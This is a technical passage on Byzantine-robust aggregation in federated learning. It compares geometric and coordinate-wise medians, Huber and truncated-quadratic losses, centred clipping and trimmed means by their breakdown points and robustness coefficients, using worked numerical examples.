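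To see why, suppose the candidate were extremely far from the honest updates. They would all lie in almost the same direction, so their unit pulls would add up to nearly n − f. The hostile updates can pull outwards with a total force of at most f. If f is less than n/2, the honest pull is stronger and moves the candidate back. If half or more of the participants are hostile and all send the same distant point, that point minimises the objective.

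The coordinate-wise median has the same breakdown point, because hostile participants can move a coordinate arbitrarily far only if they send at least half of the inputs. The table adds hostile participants who all send (M, 0), with M greater than 1, to the five-point example and lists how far each result moves along the horizontal axis.

| Hostile participants | Average | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
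|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | M/5 | 0.577 | 0 |
| 2 of 6 | M/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 of 7 | 3M/7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of 8 | M/2 | M | (1 + M)/2 |

With up to three hostile participants, both medians stay within the honest group. A fourth brings the hostile share to half, and both medians then grow with M. One extra hostile participant can therefore remove a guarantee. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (2026) also warns that a large minority can shift the geometric median significantly without breaking it, as the second and third rows show.

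In small groups, the formula can seem to allow more corrupted members than it does. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses the geometric median to combine the outputs of a panel of language-model judges. With three judges, the breakdown point is 2/3, but the panel can tolerate only one corrupted judge.

Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw's proof makes little use of the geometry of vectors. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) adapts it to spaces where only distance is defined and obtains the same fraction.

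### Rotating the axes

The coordinate-wise median's apparent advantage in the five-point example depends on the direction of the axes. With the axes used there, one hostile participant couldn't move this median at all.

Rotating all five points by 45 degrees moves the honest points to (0.707, 0.707), (−0.707, 0.707), (−0.707, −0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), and the hostile point to (0.707M, 0.707M). In each coordinate, two honest values are now −0.707 and two are 0.707. The hostile value is at least 0.707, so the middle value is 0.707. The rotation therefore moves the coordinate-wise median from the origin to (0.707, 0.707), a distance of 1.

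Rotating the axes doesn't change the distances between points, so the geometric median rotates with the points and stays 0.577 from the origin. The coordinate-wise median moved less than the geometric median in the original axes, but it moves more in the rotated axes.

Grübel (1996), in *Orthogonalization of multivariate location estimators*, calls the coordinate-wise median highly robust but considers its dependence on the axes a drawback. His alternative, the orthomedian, averages the coordinate-wise medians over all rotations of the axes. In machine learning, each axis is a parameter of the model, so the choice of axes is less arbitrary than for positions on a map. But a hostile participant who can't move the result along one axis may still be able to move it by pushing along several at once.

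### Results outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to one. For three points, it is the triangle between them. The coordinate-wise median of the updates can lie outside their convex hull, even when everyone is honest.

Suppose three participants send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has the values 0, 0 and 1, so its median is 0, and the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). This point is outside the convex hull of the updates, because the coordinates of each update, and therefore of any weighted average of them, add up to 1. Each update raises a different parameter, but the coordinate-wise median raises none of them. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is also the average.

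*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) proves that if the direction perpendicular to a flat boundary has at least three non-zero coordinates, there are three points inside the boundary whose coordinate-wise median lies outside it. The plane through the three points in the example is such a boundary, with perpendicular direction (1, 1, 1).

The geometric median never leaves the hull of its inputs. If it coincides with an input, this is obvious. Otherwise the unit pulls add up to zero, and rearranging that equation gives

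x* = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/‖xᵢ − x*‖

So x* is a weighted average of the inputs, with less weight on inputs farther from x*. Because the inputs include hostile updates, the geometric median can lie outside the convex hull of the honest ones. For example, suppose two honest updates and one hostile update are at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The honest hull is the side between the two honest updates, but the geometric median is at the centre of the triangle.

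### Computing the geometric median

The server can compute a coordinate-wise median by sorting the values in each coordinate. The geometric median has no general formula. The weighted average above can't be used to compute it directly, because the weights depend on x*, the point the server is trying to find.

Endre Weiszfeld published a way around this in 1937. The server starts with a guess, computes the weights as if the guess were correct, and takes the weighted average as its next guess. It then repeats these steps with the new guess.

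In the five-point example with M = 1,000, start at the origin. The four honest points are at a distance of 1 and get a weight of 1 each. The hostile point gets a weight of 0.001. The weighted average along the horizontal axis is

(1 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.001 × 1,000) / 4.001 ≈ 0.25

The plain average is 200, so the first pass removes nearly all of the damage. The next two passes give 0.38 and 0.45, and later passes approach 0.577.

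The method breaks down numerically if a guess lands on an input, because the distance is then zero and the weight is infinite. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, fix this by dividing by either the distance or a small number ν, whichever is larger. They set ν to one millionth in their experiments. This is the same as using a squared penalty very close to each input and the plain distance everywhere else. They prove that after t passes, the gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, up to an error of ν/2. In their experiments, three to five passes gave a good solution.

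A guess can nearly minimize the objective without being close to the geometric median, because the objective can be quite flat near its lowest point. Minsker and Strawn prove a lower limit on how fast the objective rises away from the median, provided that the points don't all lie on a line. With this limit, the server can measure the remaining total pull and stop once it is small enough to guarantee the required accuracy.

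In 2016, Cohen and colleagues found a theoretically faster algorithm, whose running time is nearly proportional to the size of the input. Minsker and Strawn credit it with the best guarantees so far, but Pillutla and colleagues doubt whether it is practical.

### Robust Federated Aggregation

Another advantage of Weiszfeld's method is that it can work with secure sums, in which the server learns only the total of the updates. Many federated learning systems use secure sums because individual updates can reveal private data.

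Suppose two participants agree on a random number. One adds it to its value before sending, and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic wraps round at some large number, like hours on a clock, so each message on its own looks completely random. When the server adds the messages, the random number cancels out, leaving the correct sum.

Secure sums make averaging easy, but a median isn't a sum. Pillutla and colleagues (2022), in the journal version of the paper, explain that a robust rule must be non-linear, while secure methods are efficient only for linear functions. For m participants with d parameters each, the extra communication needed for privacy grows like m log m for a sum but like md log m for a general non-linear function. With a million parameters, the second expression is a million times the first.

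Robust Federated Aggregation computes the geometric median through a short series of sums. The server sends its current guess to every device. Each device computes a weight from the distance between the guess and its own model. It then adds the weight to one secure sum, and its model multiplied by the weight to another. The server divides the sum of weighted models by the sum of weights to get the next guess. The experiments used three passes, so the method needs about three times as much communication as averaging. It doesn't need an estimate of how many devices are corrupted.

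The experiments covered handwritten characters from 1,000 devices and lines from Shakespeare divided among 628. In the harshest tests, corrupted devices sent models designed to reverse the sign of the average. Robust aggregation kept working in these tests, while ordinary federated averaging diverged in all but one. The exception was a language model with 1% corruption, where only about one round in 20 included a corrupted device. Robust aggregation helped less when the devices ran the correct software on corrupted data, such as photographic negatives or reversed text. In those tests, the geometric median helped a simple linear model but made little difference to the neural networks.

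With no corruption, the method was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than averaging on the handwriting task. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when each device kept some parameters local and shared the rest. Even a single pass improved robustness, so a system with slow connections could get part of the benefit without the extra communication.

The most serious limitation is that every device computes its own weight. A hostile device could ignore the formula and add any vector it likes to the secure sum. The server receives only the total, so it can't detect this, and the attack on plain averaging works again. Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that no rule built only from secure sums can withstand a fully hostile participant. The method protects against bad data, faulty hardware and manipulated models as long as the aggregation software runs correctly, which they suggest special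 hardware could enforce.

### Finding medians by counting

The coordinate-wise median offers a different way to combine privacy and robustness. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes it without a central server, using only counts.

To find the median of one coordinate, the protocol picks a number p and counts how many participants hold a value of at most p. If more than half do, the search continues below p; otherwise, it continues above p. Each count halves the remaining range, so ten counts narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

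With the nine honest values from 0.6 to 1.4 and one hostile participant, the search runs between −2 and 2. At p = 0, no honest value is at or below p, so the count is at most 1 out of 10 whatever the hostile participant answers, and the search moves up. At p = 1, five honest values are at or below p. A hostile yes raises the count to six and the search moves down, while a no leaves it at five and the search moves up. The hostile participant can affect the search only where the honest answers are nearly tied, which is close to the honest median. The search ends near 1.0 if the hostile participant always answers yes, and near 1.1 if it always answers no.

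For this to work, the protocol must keep individual answers private and prevent participants from submitting anything other than 0 or 1, such as 500. It does both with secret sharing. Each participant splits its answer b into pieces and gives one piece to each member of a small committee. A few pieces reveal nothing, but the members can add the pieces they hold from different participants to get pieces of the total. They can also jointly compute b × (1 − b), which is zero only if b is 0 or 1. If the result isn't zero, the committee replaces the answer with 0. Each hostile participant can therefore change a count by at most one.

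The committees form a tree and pass their partial totals upwards, so the protocol can handle a very large number of participants without anyone having to process everyone's answers. The committee at the top adds random noise to protect individuals further, and reveals only the noisy count. However, the noise can push a count over the threshold, just as extra hostile participants would.

The protocol tolerates fewer than a quarter of participants being hostile, although the median itself tolerates any minority. The protocol's limit is lower because it uses secure multiplication and needs reliable committees. Touat and colleagues prove that, without the noise, the squared error in each coordinate is at most a multiple of the honest variance, plus a rounding error that shrinks with more questions. With 25 hostile participants out of 100, the multiple is 3.

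They tested the search with this mix of participants, without the cryptography or the privacy noise, against two strong attacks. When the participants held similar data, a model trained on handwritten digits reached 97% accuracy under one attack and 98% under the other. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 57% and 48%, while the best competing rule reached 70% under both. That rule requires repeated calculations that take too much computation to run inside the secure protocol.

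The geometric median has a similar problem. Its weights depend on distances, and the weights and divisions take a lot of computation on shared secrets. A full vector is also much harder to check than a single 0 or 1. So the counting protocol solves the problem that Robust Federated Aggregation leaves open, but only for the coordinate-wise median.

It still requires far too much communication for large models. Finding the median of a single number with ten questions, when 10% of participants are hostile, requires the busiest participant to handle 392 gigabytes in a group of 1,000 and 1.99 terabytes in a group of a million. At one gigabit per second, 1.99 terabytes takes almost four and a half hours to transfer, and the amount of data rises in proportion to the number of parameters. It grows very slowly with the size of the group, and for a million participants, 1% of them hostile, it is 722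 times less than the closest alternative requires. In the largest group, about 90% of the communication goes to generating the privacy noise, so a version that generated noise with less communication, or used none, would need far less.

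## Does the protection come from changing the norm or from dropping the square?

The protection comes from dropping the square. The average minimizes the sum of squared distances to the updates, while both medians minimize the sum of unsquared distances. The norm only determines which median results, with ℓ2 giving the geometric median and ℓ1 the coordinate-wise median.

The usual terminology makes this hard to see. Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, write that minimising the "ℓ1 loss" gives the geometric median, although the geometric median uses Euclidean distances. Their "ℓ1" means that the distance is raised to the first power, not that it is measured in the ℓ1 norm.

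### Four objectives on the same five points

Take the five-point example again, with honest participants at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a hostile one at (1,000, 0). The server can use either norm and can square the distances or not. In all four cases the result lies on the horizontal axis, at these positions:

| Norm | Squared distances | Unsquared distances |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 199.6 | 0 |
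| ℓ2 | 200 | 0.577 |

Three of these are the average and the two medians. The fourth uses the squared ℓ1 norm. For 0 ≤ x < 1,000, the point (x, 0) has ℓ1 distances |1 − x|, 1 + x, 1 + x, 1 + x and 1,000 − x from the five inputs. The sum of their squares has slope 10x + 4 − 2,000, which is zero at x = 199.6. Changing the norm while keeping the square therefore gives almost no protection here.

With a single coordinate, the choice of norm doesn't matter. Every norm is then the absolute value times a constant, so minimizing the sum of squared distances gives the mean and minimizing the sum of unsquared distances gives the median.

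### Powers between one and two

Squaring raises the distance to the power p = 2, and the medians use p = 1. The powers in between show where the protection starts.

Suppose n − 1 honest participants send the zero vector and a hostile one sends a vector of length M, in whichever norm the objective uses. If the result has length t, the triangle inequality puts it at least M − t from the hostile vector, and points on the straight line between the two achieve exactly that. The server therefore only has to choose the t that minimises

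(n − 1)tᵖ + (M − t)ᵖ

For p above 1, the slope is zero when (n − 1)tᵖ⁻¹ = (M − t)ᵖ⁻¹. Taking the (p − 1)-th root of both sides and solving for t gives

t = M / (1 + (n − 1)^(1/(p−1)))

At p = 1 the objective is (n − 1)t + M − t. This rises with t whenever n is more than 2, so the lowest point is at t = 0. For ten participants and M = 1,000, the results are:

| Power p | Distance the result moves |
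|---|---|
| 3 | 250 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 12.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.0000003 |
| 1 | 0 |

Aveni, Bladt and Mukherjee (2024) treat these rules as one family in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Fréchet Means*. As p grows to infinity, the result approaches the Chebyshev centre, the point that minimizes the largest distance to any input. In this example that is the midpoint, 500, so the hostile participant has as much influence as the nine honest ones together.

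For every p above 1, the result moves in proportion to M, so one participant can still move it anywhere. *Transformed Fréchet Means for Robust Estimation in Hadamard Spaces* (Schötz, 2025) proves that, for p above 1 and up to 2, the result moves at least in proportion to one input's distance once that input is far enough away, however the other inputs are arranged.

The constant of proportionality can be tiny, though. At p = 1.1, the hostile vector needs a length of about 3.5 billion to move the result by 1. Few accidents would produce a vector that long, but an attacker can send one, since ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers go up to about 3 × 10³⁸. A power slightly above 1 therefore protects fairly well against faults but not against a hostile participant.

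Schötz recommends such powers for a different problem, heavy tails, where honest data occasionally contain very large values. The resulting estimate still reflects how large those values are, which a median mostly ignores. The estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n even for some data with infinite variance.

### A limit on the pull is enough

An input at distance u pulls with a force of p × uᵖ⁻¹. This force grows with distance without limit when p is above 1, and is constant when p = 1.

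Huber (1984) showed in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that the force doesn't have to be constant. His theorem covers one-dimensional rules that minimise a sum of symmetric penalties. These rules have a breakdown point of one half if the force never weakens with distance and never exceeds some limit.

The reason is the same balance of forces that protects the geometric median, with this limit in place of a force of one.

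Schötz proves a similar result in any number of dimensions, and in many curved spaces, for convex penalties whose pull grows at a steady or slowing rate. The breakdown point is one half if the pull has a limit, but otherwise an arbitrarily small share of the data can move the estimate any distance.

One of Schötz's examples has a pull of log(1 + u) at distance u, which grows without limit but extremely slowly. With nine honest inputs at 0 and a hostile one at 1,000, the result is about 1.15. Moving the hostile input to one billion raises the result to about 9. The breakdown point is as bad as the average's, but the result grows only like the ninth root of the hostile input's distance.

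Chao (1986), in *On M and P estimators that have breakdown point equal to 1/2*, gives a condition on the penalty ρ itself, for any number of coordinates. Suppose ρ is symmetric, never negative, zero at the origin and unbounded. If it also satisfies the triangle inequality,

ρ(x + y) ≤ ρ(x) + ρ(y)

then the breakdown point is one half. Every norm satisfies the triangle inequality by definition, so every unsquared norm gives this protection.

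Chao also proves a partial converse. A breakdown point of one half requires that adding a fixed vector y to x never raises the penalty by more than a bound that depends only on y. Squaring fails this condition even in one dimension, because (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1, which grows with x.

### The Huber loss

Since only distant inputs need a limit on their pull, a rule can square short distances and leave long ones unsquared. Huber proposed such a penalty in 1964. For a distance u and a threshold τ, the Huber loss is

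½u² if u ≤ τ, and τu − ½τ² if u > τ

The pull equals the distance up to τ and stays at τ beyond it. Zhao and colleagues apply the loss to Euclidean distances between vectors. The result approaches the mean as τ grows and the geometric median as τ shrinks to zero.

For the inputs 1, 2 and 6, the result moves from the median to the mean as τ increases. With τ = 1 it is the median, 2. With τ = 2 it is 2.5, where the first two inputs pull left with forces of 1.5 and 0.5, balancing the third input's maximum pull of 2 to the right. With τ = 3 it is the mean, 3. Replacing the 6 with 6,000,000 changes none of these three results.

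This also makes the rule more accurate than a median when everyone is honest. With normally distributed values, a threshold of 1.345 standard deviations gives a variance about 5% higher than the mean's, compared with 57% for the median.

The breakdown point is at least one half for any finite threshold, and *Huber means on Riemannian manifolds* (2024) proves that this holds on curved spaces too. But a badly chosen threshold can make that guarantee worthless. In the group of ten, nine honest participants send values from 0.6 to 1.4 and a hostile one sends −19. If all the honest values are within τ of the result z and the hostile one isn't, the honest pulls add up to 9(1 − z) and the hostile pull is −τ. The result is therefore

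z = 1 − τ/9

This is 0.9 when τ = 0.9, reasonably close to the honest mean of 1, but −1 when τ = 18, the same value the attacker gets from plain averaging.

Zhao and colleagues set the threshold τ from the expected noise in an honest gradient, so when all participants hold similar amounts of data, the server doesn't need to know how many are hostile. They compute the result with a version of Weiszfeld's method. An input within the threshold gets a weight of 1, and one further away gets a weight of τ divided by its distance.

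They also suggest a smaller threshold for participants with more data, because their honest gradients should be less noisy. In their experiments with unequal data, a participant with m examples had a weight of m and a threshold of 2/√m, so its maximum pull was 2√m. Someone who falsely claimed to hold 100 times as much data would have only ten times as much pull.

The experiments used 500 participants, 20% of them hostile, and four attacks, including one designed to defeat the Huber rule. The Huber rule did best overall, although the coordinate-wise median was only slightly worse on handwritten digits. These results are good evidence that the method works when honest participants draw from similar data. The theory also allows moderate differences between participants, but its error bound grows as those differences increase.

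### Centred clipping

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, arrived at almost the same rule from a different direction. In centred clipping, the server starts with a guess v and looks at each update's difference from it. It shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ, keeping the direction, and adds the average of the results to the guess:

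new v = v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

Each shortened difference equals the pull of that input under the Huber loss. A step of centred clipping therefore moves the guess by the average pull, and the guess stops moving when the pulls cancel, which is where the Huber objective is lowest. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) accordingly list centred clipping and Huber minimisation under one name in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) prove that the two are equivalent.

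The equivalence concerns the point the steps converge to, but by default Karimireddy and colleagues take just one step, starting from the previous round's result. In the group of ten with τ = 0.9, successive steps from v = 0 give 0.66, 0.876 and 0.898, approaching 0.9. A single step does much better from a good starting point, such as the honest mean of 1, where it gives 0.91.

A single step from zero is the same as capping the length of every update. Centring the cap on a good guess instead of zero allows a much smaller threshold, because honest updates usually differ from each other by less than their own length when the noise is low.

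Each step of centred clipping also needs only one pass through the updates. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) points out that rules of this form are decomposable, so the server can process each update separately once it has the guess. A median has to compare the updates with each other. Centred clipping can therefore work with secure sums, but if devices clip their own updates, a hostile one could skip the clipping, just as it could ignore the weights in Robust Federated Aggregation.

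### How strong the guarantees are

The original guarantee for centred clipping is weak. It covers a hostile share, δ, of at most 10%. After many steps, it bounds the expected squared error by 4,000δρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. With 10% hostile participants, the bound is 400ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to find the best constants.

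Later proofs give much better bounds. Gaucher and colleagues give Huber aggregation a robustness coefficient κ of 2f/(n − 3f), which applies when fewer than a third of participants are hostile. With two hostile participants out of ten, this bound is 1, the upper bound for the geometric median is about 7.1, and no rule can have a coefficient below 1/3. If nobody is hostile, the Huber bound falls to 0, so the rule returns the honest mean exactly, while the bound for the geometric median is still 4.

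These coefficients need a threshold that adapts to the updates. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) proves that centred clipping with a fixed threshold has no finite κ. Suppose every honest participant sends 0 and every hostile one sends τ/2. Starting from 0, the rule clips nothing and returns the plain average, fτ/(2n). With two hostile participants out of ten and τ = 1, the result is 0.1. The honest updates have zero variance, so κ times their variance is 0 for any finite κ and cannot bound this error. Both medians would return 0 here, and neither has a threshold to set.

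Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with thresholds of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, and found that accuracy was stable across all three. A 10,000-fold change in the threshold would probably have affected accuracy if the rule had been doing a lot of clipping. Wang and colleagues note that the attacks in that paper sent vectors no longer than the honest ones, so the experiment probably offers little guidance on setting the threshold against longer ones.

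### Ignoring distant inputs altogether

Under the Huber loss, an obviously wrong hostile input at −19 still pulls with force τ. Wang and colleagues calculate the resulting bias when up to about a third of the participants are hostile. If the distant inputs all pull in the same direction and τ follows a formula given below, the squared error is δ/(1 − 2δ) times the honest variance. That factor is the lowest κ any rule can have, so the bias is no larger than the best achievable worst-case bound. But when the hostile inputs are easy to spot, a rule could do better than that bound.

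Their alternative is the truncated-quadratic loss:

½u² if u ≤ τ, and ½τ² if u > τ

The server starts with a guess, then repeatedly adds up the differences from the guess to each input within τ of it, divides the sum by n, and moves the guess by the result. Inputs farther away than τ do not move the guess, because the penalty is constant beyond that threshold.

Whether this helps depends on what the attacker sends. In the group of ten with τ = 0.9, the rules give:

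| Hostile value | Average | Median | Huber | Truncated quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −19 | −1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The truncated quadratic removes −19 completely and recovers the mean of the honest values. But if a hostile participant sends 0.2, that value is within the threshold and counts in full. Both threshold rules then return the plain average, and the median does better than either. An attacker who knows the rule would choose the moderate value.

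The theory agrees with this. Wang and colleagues prove the same upper bound on κ for the truncated quadratic as for Huber:

4δ / (1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

This bound is 4 when 20% of participants are hostile. Unlike the bound from Gaucher and colleagues, it applies to any hostile minority, but it grows very quickly as the hostile share approaches one half.

### Nine hostile participants out of nineteen

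Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with 19 points in a plane. Ten honest points are scattered around (0, 0) with variance 1, and nine hostile points are packed around (10, 10) with variance 0.1. After 100 steps, the Huber result is clearly away from the true honest mean, even when the steps start there. The truncated-quadratic result ends near the honest mean whether the steps start there or at the average of all 19 points.

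The Huber estimate is biased because nine hostile inputs beyond the threshold pull it with a combined force of about 9τ. The ten honest inputs can balance this only by pulling back with an average force of 0.9τ, so the estimate must lie at least about 0.9τ from the honest mean.

The truncated quadratic's success is less reassuring than it looks. With nine hostile points out of 19, its bound on κ is about 1,400, compared with 400 for the geometric median. Huber's 1984 paper also shows that a penalty with an upper limit typically has a breakdown point slightly below one half. To see why, suppose ten honest points each lie 1 unit from their mean, nine hostile points share one distant position, and τ = 2. The objective at the honest mean is 10 × ½ + 9 × 2 = 23. At the hostile position it is 10 × 2 = 20, which is lower because the hostile points are more tightly packed.

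With τ = 4, the honest mean has the lower objective value, 77 against 80. But in the example from Wang and colleagues, their formula shrinks τ almost to the typical distance between an honest point and the honest mean. The objective's minimum is then probably among the hostile points, and the method finds the honest ones because of where it starts and how τ shrinks as it runs.

### The price of having no pull

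The squared, unsquared and Huber objectives are all convex, so any point where the pulls cancel is a lowest point. The truncated-quadratic objective isn't convex, so the steps can get stuck at a point that isn't the lowest. In the group of ten, if the server starts from the plain average, −1, with τ fixed at 0.9, the nearest honest value is 1.6 away and the hostile one is 18 away. Both distances are greater than τ, so no value pulls on the guess and the server returns −1.

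Wang and colleagues avoid this with a threshold that depends on the guess:

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) × (D² + V)

where D is the distance from the guess to the honest mean and V is the honest variance. At the guess of −1, D is 2 and τ is about 6, which is enough to reach all the honest values and still exclude −19.

The server has no access to D or V, so it estimates them. It uses the coordinate-wise median in place of the honest mean. To estimate the spread, it squares the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the inputs from their median) in each coordinate and adds up the squares. In the group of ten, the median is 0.95 and the median absolute deviation is 0.25, so the estimated variance is 0.0625, close to the true value of 0.067. The rule therefore depends on medians to decide which inputs are distant enough to discard.

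The formula also requires a value for δ, the hostile share. Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating δ only weakens the guarantee, while underestimating it can make training diverge. They suggest setting δ to the largest possible minority, and in their experiments this reduced accuracy only slightly.

### What happened in training

The main experiments used six attacks. One reverses the honest mean and enlarges it, to about 6 times its length with 7 hostile participants out of 20 and about 16 times with 4 out of 25. Bit-flipping reverses the sign of a participant's gradient. An attack called "a little is enough" hides its vectors within the spread of the honest ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with 7 hostile participants out of 20 for handwritten digits and 4 out of 25 for CIFAR-10. The data differed moderately from one participant to another.

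| Task and attack | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Huber | Truncated quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, enlarged reversed mean | 57.8 | 89.4 | 81.5 | 96.5 |
| Digits, bit-flipping | 83.6 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 95.4 |
| Digits, a little is enough | 91.9 | 90.4 | 94.3 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10, enlarged reversed mean | 51.2 | 54.7 | 42.2 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-10, a little is enough | 57.8 | 53.3 | 70.7 | 69.1 |

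The truncated quadratic performs much better than Huber against the enlarged vectors and slightly worse against the hidden ones, as the ten-participant example suggests. Wang and colleagues lengthened the reversed-mean attack because its usual vectors are so short that plain averaging can handle them. This change favours a rule that discards distant vectors. None of the six attacks was designed against the truncated quadratic, whereas Zhao and colleagues designed an attack against their own rule.

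Wang and colleagues attribute the Huber rule's failures to a bias that grows with the hostile share, but bias alone can't explain why its accuracy sometimes rose with more hostile participants. Against the enlarged vectors, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 11% with two hostile participants to 36% with three and 42% with four, and accuracy on the digits rose from 32% with five to 81% with seven. The threshold in Wang and colleagues' formula is larger when fewer participants are hostile, so a poorly set threshold may have caused part of the loss in accuracy. A better-tuned Huber rule might have come closer to the truncated quadratic.

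## How far can a hostile minority still move a median?

As long as fewer than half of the participants are hostile, the hostile ones can move either median only a limited distance. That distance can still be large, depending on the hostile share and on how far apart the honest updates are, which can be very far in a model with millions of parameters.

### Measuring the error against the honest spread

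The robustness coefficient κ, used earlier to compare Krum with Multi-Krum, puts a number on this. Its formal definition comes from Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. Take any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them, and let x̄ be the mean of the group. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κV

where V is the variance of the group, the average squared distance of its members from x̄. The group S stands for the honest participants. The inequality has to hold for every group of that size, because the server doesn't know which one is honest.

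Taking square roots shows that the result lies within √κ times √V of the honest mean, where √V is roughly how far a typical honest update lies from that mean. If κ is 4 and √V is 10, the error is at most 20.

The plain average has no finite κ, for the same reason that centred clipping with a fixed threshold has none. If every honest participant sends 0, then κV is 0 for any finite κ, but a single hostile participant who sends 1 moves the average to 1/n. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) use the case of identical honest inputs as a sanity check. A robust rule should return the input they share, as a majority vote would.

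### The published coefficients

The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. In each coordinate, the server sorts the n values, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2f. In the group of ten with a hostile −19, the server drops −19 and 1.4 when f = 1, and the other eight values average 0.95, the same as the median. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires a value for f.

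Allouah and colleagues prove these coefficients. The last column is for 20 participants, three of them hostile, so δ = 0.15.

| Rule | κ | At δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 5.90 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 5.90 |
| Trimmed mean | (6f/(n − 2f)) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 1.56 |
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.21 |

In terms of distance, either median is at most 2.43√V from the honest mean, and the trimmed mean is at most 1.25√V from it. No rule can guarantee a distance below 0.46√V. The coefficients depend only on the hostile share δ, not on the size of the group, because f/(n − 2f) equals δ/(1 − 2δ). Wang and colleagues list the coefficients in terms of δ.

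The coefficient for the geometric median follows from the shorter proof given earlier, which puts that median within 2(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the average honest distance. Squaring this bound gives the coefficient, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The same coefficient holds for the coordinate-wise median. The two medians are identical when there is only one coordinate, so the squared bound holds in each coordinate, and it holds for the whole vector because squared distances add up over the coordinates.

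Coefficients from different papers aren't always comparable. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* defines the coefficient without the squares, so the geometric median's coefficient there is 2.43 for the same hostile share.

The lower limit comes from an ambiguous set of inputs. Suppose 17 participants send 0 and three send 1. If the three who sent 1 are hostile, the honest variance is 0 and the rule has to return 0. But the hostile participants could instead be three of those who sent 0. The honest mean is then 3/17, or about 0.18, and the honest variance is about 0.145. Returning 0 in this case gives a squared error of about 0.031, which is 0.21 times the variance. The server can't avoid this error because it receives the same 20 numbers in both cases.

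### Sharper figures for two of the rules

The table compares upper bounds, and some of these are far from the true worst case. The medians' bounds are almost four times as large as the trimmed mean's, but that gap may not reflect how the rules compare in their actual worst cases. A simple fact about variance gives better figures for the rules that work coordinate by coordinate.

Suppose that a share q of the honest values average D above the honest mean. These values contribute at least qD² to the variance. To balance them, the other values must average qD/(1 − q) below the mean, which contributes at least q²D²/(1 − q) more. The total is qD²/(1 − q), and therefore

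D² ≤ ((1 − q)/q) × V

Suppose the median lies D above the honest mean. At least n/2 − f of the n − f honest values are at or above the median, so q is at least (n/2 − f)/(n − f). Substituting this bound gives the coordinate-wise median a coefficient of n/(n − 2f). With three hostile participants out of 20, the coefficient is 1.43 rather than 5.90.

For the trimmed mean, raising a hostile value never lowers the result, so the worst case has all the hostile values at one end. If they are all at the top, the server drops them along with the f lowest honest values and averages the remaining n − 2f honest values. Then q is (n − 2f)/(n − f), which gives a coefficient of f/(n − 2f), or 0.21. This equals the lower limit, so no rule has a better worst case by this measure.

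The coordinate-wise median's true coefficient can't be much below 1.43. Suppose nine honest participants send 0, while eight honest and three hostile ones send 1. The median is 1 and the honest mean is 8/17, so the squared error is 1.125 times the honest variance. All these inputs lie on a line, where the two medians agree, so the geometric median's true coefficient is also at least 1.125 and could be anywhere from there to 5.90.

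The trimmed mean therefore has a real advantage in the worst case, and it is larger than the published bounds suggest.

### Why a tiny hostile share can still matter

When few participants are hostile, f/(n − 2f) is close to f/n. With one hostile participant in 1,000, the trimmed mean's coefficient is about 0.001. Allouah and colleagues call a coefficient of order f/n optimal because the lower limit on the coefficient shrinks at the same rate.

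The medians' coefficients don't shrink like this. As f/n approaches zero, the published bound for both medians approaches 4, and the sharper bound for the coordinate-wise median approaches 1. A better proof could not lower these limits to zero. Suppose 500 honest participants send −1, another 500 send 1, and one hostile participant also sends 1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. The median is 1, so its squared error equals the honest variance even though only 0.1% of the participants are hostile. The trimmed mean, after dropping one value at each end, is about 0.001. Allouah and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the coefficient of either median, or of Krum, is at least 1/3 whenever there is a hostile participant.

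Most of this error arises because a median is a poor estimate of a mean when the honest values form two clusters. Even without the hostile participant, every point from −1 to 1 is a median of the honest values, and the hostile value only determines which end the median takes. The median's weakness on clustered values is also why nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with those closest to it before applying the rule, can lower κ.

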